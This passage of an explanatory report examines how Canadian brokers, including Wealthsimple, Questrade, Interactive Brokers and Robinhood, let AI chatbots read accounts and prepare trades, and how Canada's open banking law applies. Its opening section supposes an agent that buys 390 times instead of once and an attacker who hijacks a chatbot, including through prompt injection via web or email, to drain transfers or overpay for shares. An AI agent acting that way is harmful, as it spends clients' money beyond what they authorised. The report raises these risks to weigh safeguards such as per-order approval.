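**Executing transactions.** At this level, a mistake can cost money before the client sees it. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2 per cent or more in a day. Suppose an agent checks the price every minute and buys each time it finds the stock down 2 per cent, instead of once that day. If the stock stays down for all 390 minutes of the trading session, the agent spends $39,000 instead of $100. A client who had to approve each order would probably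 reject the second one.

An attacker who controlled a chatbot with permission to send e-Transfers could take up to $5,000 a day and $10,000 a week under Wealthsimple's standard limits. Permission to trade is safer because the money stays in the client's account, but an attacker could still profit by buying a rarely traded stock at $1 and having the chatbot buy 5,000 of those shares from them at $4. The client would pay $20,000 for shares worth about $5,000. Kraken advises customers to treat an agent that can make live trades like a logged-in user.

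Wealthsimple's plan, as Chouiekh describes it, stops at preparing transactions.

### What changes from Penny

ChatGPT and Claude can read the web, which Penny can't. That makes them more useful for some tasks, such as checking a contractor's invoice against the business's website. People can also connect their email to these chatbots, so a client could ask for "the plumber's bill from last week" without finding and uploading it.

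Web and email access exposes a chatbot to prompt injection and gives attackers a way to steal account data. Wealthsimple's permissions limit what a chatbot can do at Wealthsimple but don't control what it does with the data afterwards. A cautious client could connect the account but leave email disconnected, or turn off web search when asking about their money.

Account data also have to leave Wealthsimple's systems, because OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model that processes them. So Wealthsimple's promise that client information "never leaves the platform" can't apply to these connections. Clients will have to consider the AI company's privacy policy as well as Wealthsimple's.

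Revoking a connection stops new requests, but it doesn't remove data the chatbot has already received. Questrade warns its clients about this and says it doesn't control or monitor how their AI agent uses the data. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* describes some protections in a separate ChatGPT feature for linking financial accounts. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers, and OpenAI deletes the synced data after the user disconnects an account. Wealthsimple's connection may not work the same way. Even if it does, a balance that ChatGPT mentioned in a conversation might remain in the chat history.

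A client may also find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. If Penny gives a wrong RRSP limit, the client can argue that Wealthsimple's own service misinformed them, but if ChatGPT gives it, Wealthsimple can reply that another company's product made the error. Questrade already says in its guide that an agent's answers come from that agent and are not Questrade's opinion or recommendation. This also matters for investment advice, because an outside chatbot may tell a client to sell a share, which a self-directed broker's own assistant can't do.

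### Brokers that already offer such connections

Questrade announced its connection on 29 July 2026, more than three months before Wealthsimple announced its plan. Riehl (2026) reports in *Questrade is remaking its platform for an AI-driven investing market* that clients can use Claude or ChatGPT to look at their portfolios, research investments and start trades, which they confirm in Questrade's app. Questrade claimed to be the first in Canada to offer this. Riehl cautions that nobody knows how many consumers want to use AI in their finances.

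| Broker | What the chatbot can read | What it can do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questrade | Balances, positions, 90 days of activity, linked outside accounts | Draft orders, if the client allows it; no money transfers | The client approves each order on their phone |
| Interactive Brokers | Positions, cash, past transactions and other data the client authorizes | Draft trade instructions | The client submits each order |
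| Robinhood | All the client's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers | Place and cancel orders in one separate account | The client can let the agent trade without asking |
| Wealthsimple (planned) | Whatever the client chooses, with no list published yet | Prepare transactions | The client approves within Wealthsimple |

Questrade's setup is the closest to what Wealthsimple has described. Clients can give the chatbot read-only access, and trading requires an additional security check. Before each order, the chatbot must show a preview with the stock, quantity, order type, estimated cost and commission. The client then approves or declines the order on their phone, which should also help if someone has taken over the computer running the chatbot.

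It is less clear how approval works for Questrade's Flows, which are trading rules that clients write in plain language. Riehl reports that a Flow runs automatically when its conditions are met, but Questrade says in its guide that clients review and approve every order before it goes out. One tap could authorize many trades if clients approve only the rule, but if they must approve each order, a Flow meant to buy during a brief price drop may have to wait until the client looks at their phone. Wealthsimple will have to make the same choice if it lets chatbots set up recurring investments.

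At Interactive Brokers, an American firm, the chatbot's draft instructions go to a separate "AI Instructions" tab, where the client can edit, submit or ignore them. In *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the company promises that instructions "never become orders automatically". Clients have to open the tab themselves, which takes more effort than tapping a notification but may make them less likely to approve an instruction by reflex.

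Setup is also simpler at Interactive Brokers. Clients can find the company in the connector directories of Claude and ChatGPT, as Praissman (2026) explains in *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*. According to Questrade's guide, its ChatGPT users must turn on "Developer mode" and paste in a server address. Someone who copied the address from a fraudulent guide could end up on a fake login page, so Wealthsimple would do well to get its connection listed in the directories.

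Robinhood launched its version in May 2026 and relies less on approval. An agent can place trades without confirmation if the client has told it to, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Instead, Robinhood limits possible losses by confining trades to a separate account. If that account held $2,000 and the client couldn't borrow, the faulty agent in the earlier example would have to stop after 20 purchases of $100. The agent can still read every account the client has at Robinhood, so the separate account protects the client's money much better than their privacy.

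Robinhood also lets customers disable an agent instantly, and its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did (Robinhood, 2026). That comparison would be useful in a dispute over a mistake. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at first, but the comparison site Finder reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, while approvals for trades are still rolling out.

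The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Its customers can use prompts to place trades and set up savings plans, according to Fortune (2026).

These products are mostly for investing. Questrade rules out moving money through its connection, so Wealthsimple will go further if it lets chatbots prepare e-Transfers. A payment to the wrong person may leave the client with nothing, while a bad trade usually leaves them with something they can sell. Wealthsimple could start with trades and transfers between a client's own accounts, then add payments to other people once it knows how often clients reject the chatbots' drafts.

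### Canada's consumer-driven banking framework

Wealthsimple can open its own accounts to chatbots without a new law, but it can't make RBC or TD do the same. Consumer-driven banking, or open banking, is Canada's legal framework for sharing financial data at the customer's request. The Consumer-Driven Banking Act received royal assent on 26 March 2026, according to the law firm Blakes (2026). The government published draft regulations in June and took comments until 26 August.

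Customers can't use the framework yet. EconoTimes' *Canada Assigns FDX, OBSI Roles in Consumer-Driven Banking* (2026) reports that the government had not set a start date as of 20 November. That day, the government chose Financial Data Exchange to develop the technical standard and the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments to handle unresolved complaints. The Bank of Canada is still consulting on how it will accredit companies, with comments due by 8 December.

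The Bank of Canada will accredit companies, keep a public register of them and supervise the consumer-driven banking system, according to Canada Gazette's *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026). It can fine a company up to $10 million for a violation. The finance minister decides which large banks must take part and can exclude companies on national security grounds. Other institutions, including credit unions and registered payment companies such as Wealthsimple Payments Inc., can choose to join. If Wealthsimple joins, it will receive data from the banks and will have to share its own clients' data on request.

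Customers will be able to share data on chequing and savings accounts, payment products, investments and loans. Institutions can't charge for sharing it, and under the draft regulations they must provide at least 24 months of history. Customers will have to renew their consent at least once a year. The law excludes data that an institution has substantially enhanced, which would probably include a bank's prediction of how much a customer will spend next month.

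An assistant like Penny could see RRSP contributions, which a linked account's balance doesn't show, in the transaction history, but only from institutions that had joined the framework.

The first phase of Canada's national open banking framework will let companies read data but not start payments. A legal summary on Mondaq, written after the government tabled the bill in November 2025, put payments and account switching in a later phase and expected full implementation by mid-2027. That timeline now looks optimistic. *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors* (Brownell, 2026) reported on 5 November that the government was still delaying the original framework. In late November, *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026) still described payment access as an eventual step. Wealthsimple's chatbots could therefore prepare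 transactions well before customers can start a payment through the framework.

The framework doesn't appear to have specific rules for AI agents, but under its general rules, OpenAI or Anthropic would need accreditation to receive data directly. Accreditation requires a place of business in Canada, suitable insurance and security controls. The finance minister would have 60 days to decide whether to start a national security review and another 180 days to conduct it, and could extend both periods.

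An accredited company might instead pass the data on. Suppose Wealthsimple receives a client's RBC transactions through the framework and the client has also connected Claude. The rules generally let a company use data only for purposes the customer expressly agreed to, so consent to see RBC transactions in Wealthsimple's app might not cover sending them to Anthropic. Wealthsimple would be more likely to comply if it asked for separate consent.

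Banks would have limited power to keep AI companies out. They asked for broad exceptions to the duty to share data, but the government declined. Under the draft regulations, a bank may refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that sharing would harm the customer or threaten the system's security, and it must report each refusal to the Bank of Canada. A general worry about AI probably wouldn't meet that test without evidence about a particular agent or company.

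The framework also divides responsibility for losses that happen while companies share data. The company requesting the data must get the customer's consent and receive the data securely, while the institution providing it must verify the customer's identity and send it securely. If a bank sent a client's data to a fraudster because it failed to check who was asking, it would be liable for the client's direct financial loss. These rules don't seem to cover a chatbot that receives correct data and then gives the client a wrong answer.

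The Act includes a ban on screen scraping, but the government has not brought it into force or set a date. About nine million Canadians share financial data this way, according to the Canada Gazette, so an immediate ban could cut many of them off from services they use. Until the replacement for screen scraping works, federal law won't stop customers from giving their passwords to an outside agent, even if their bank's terms forbid it.
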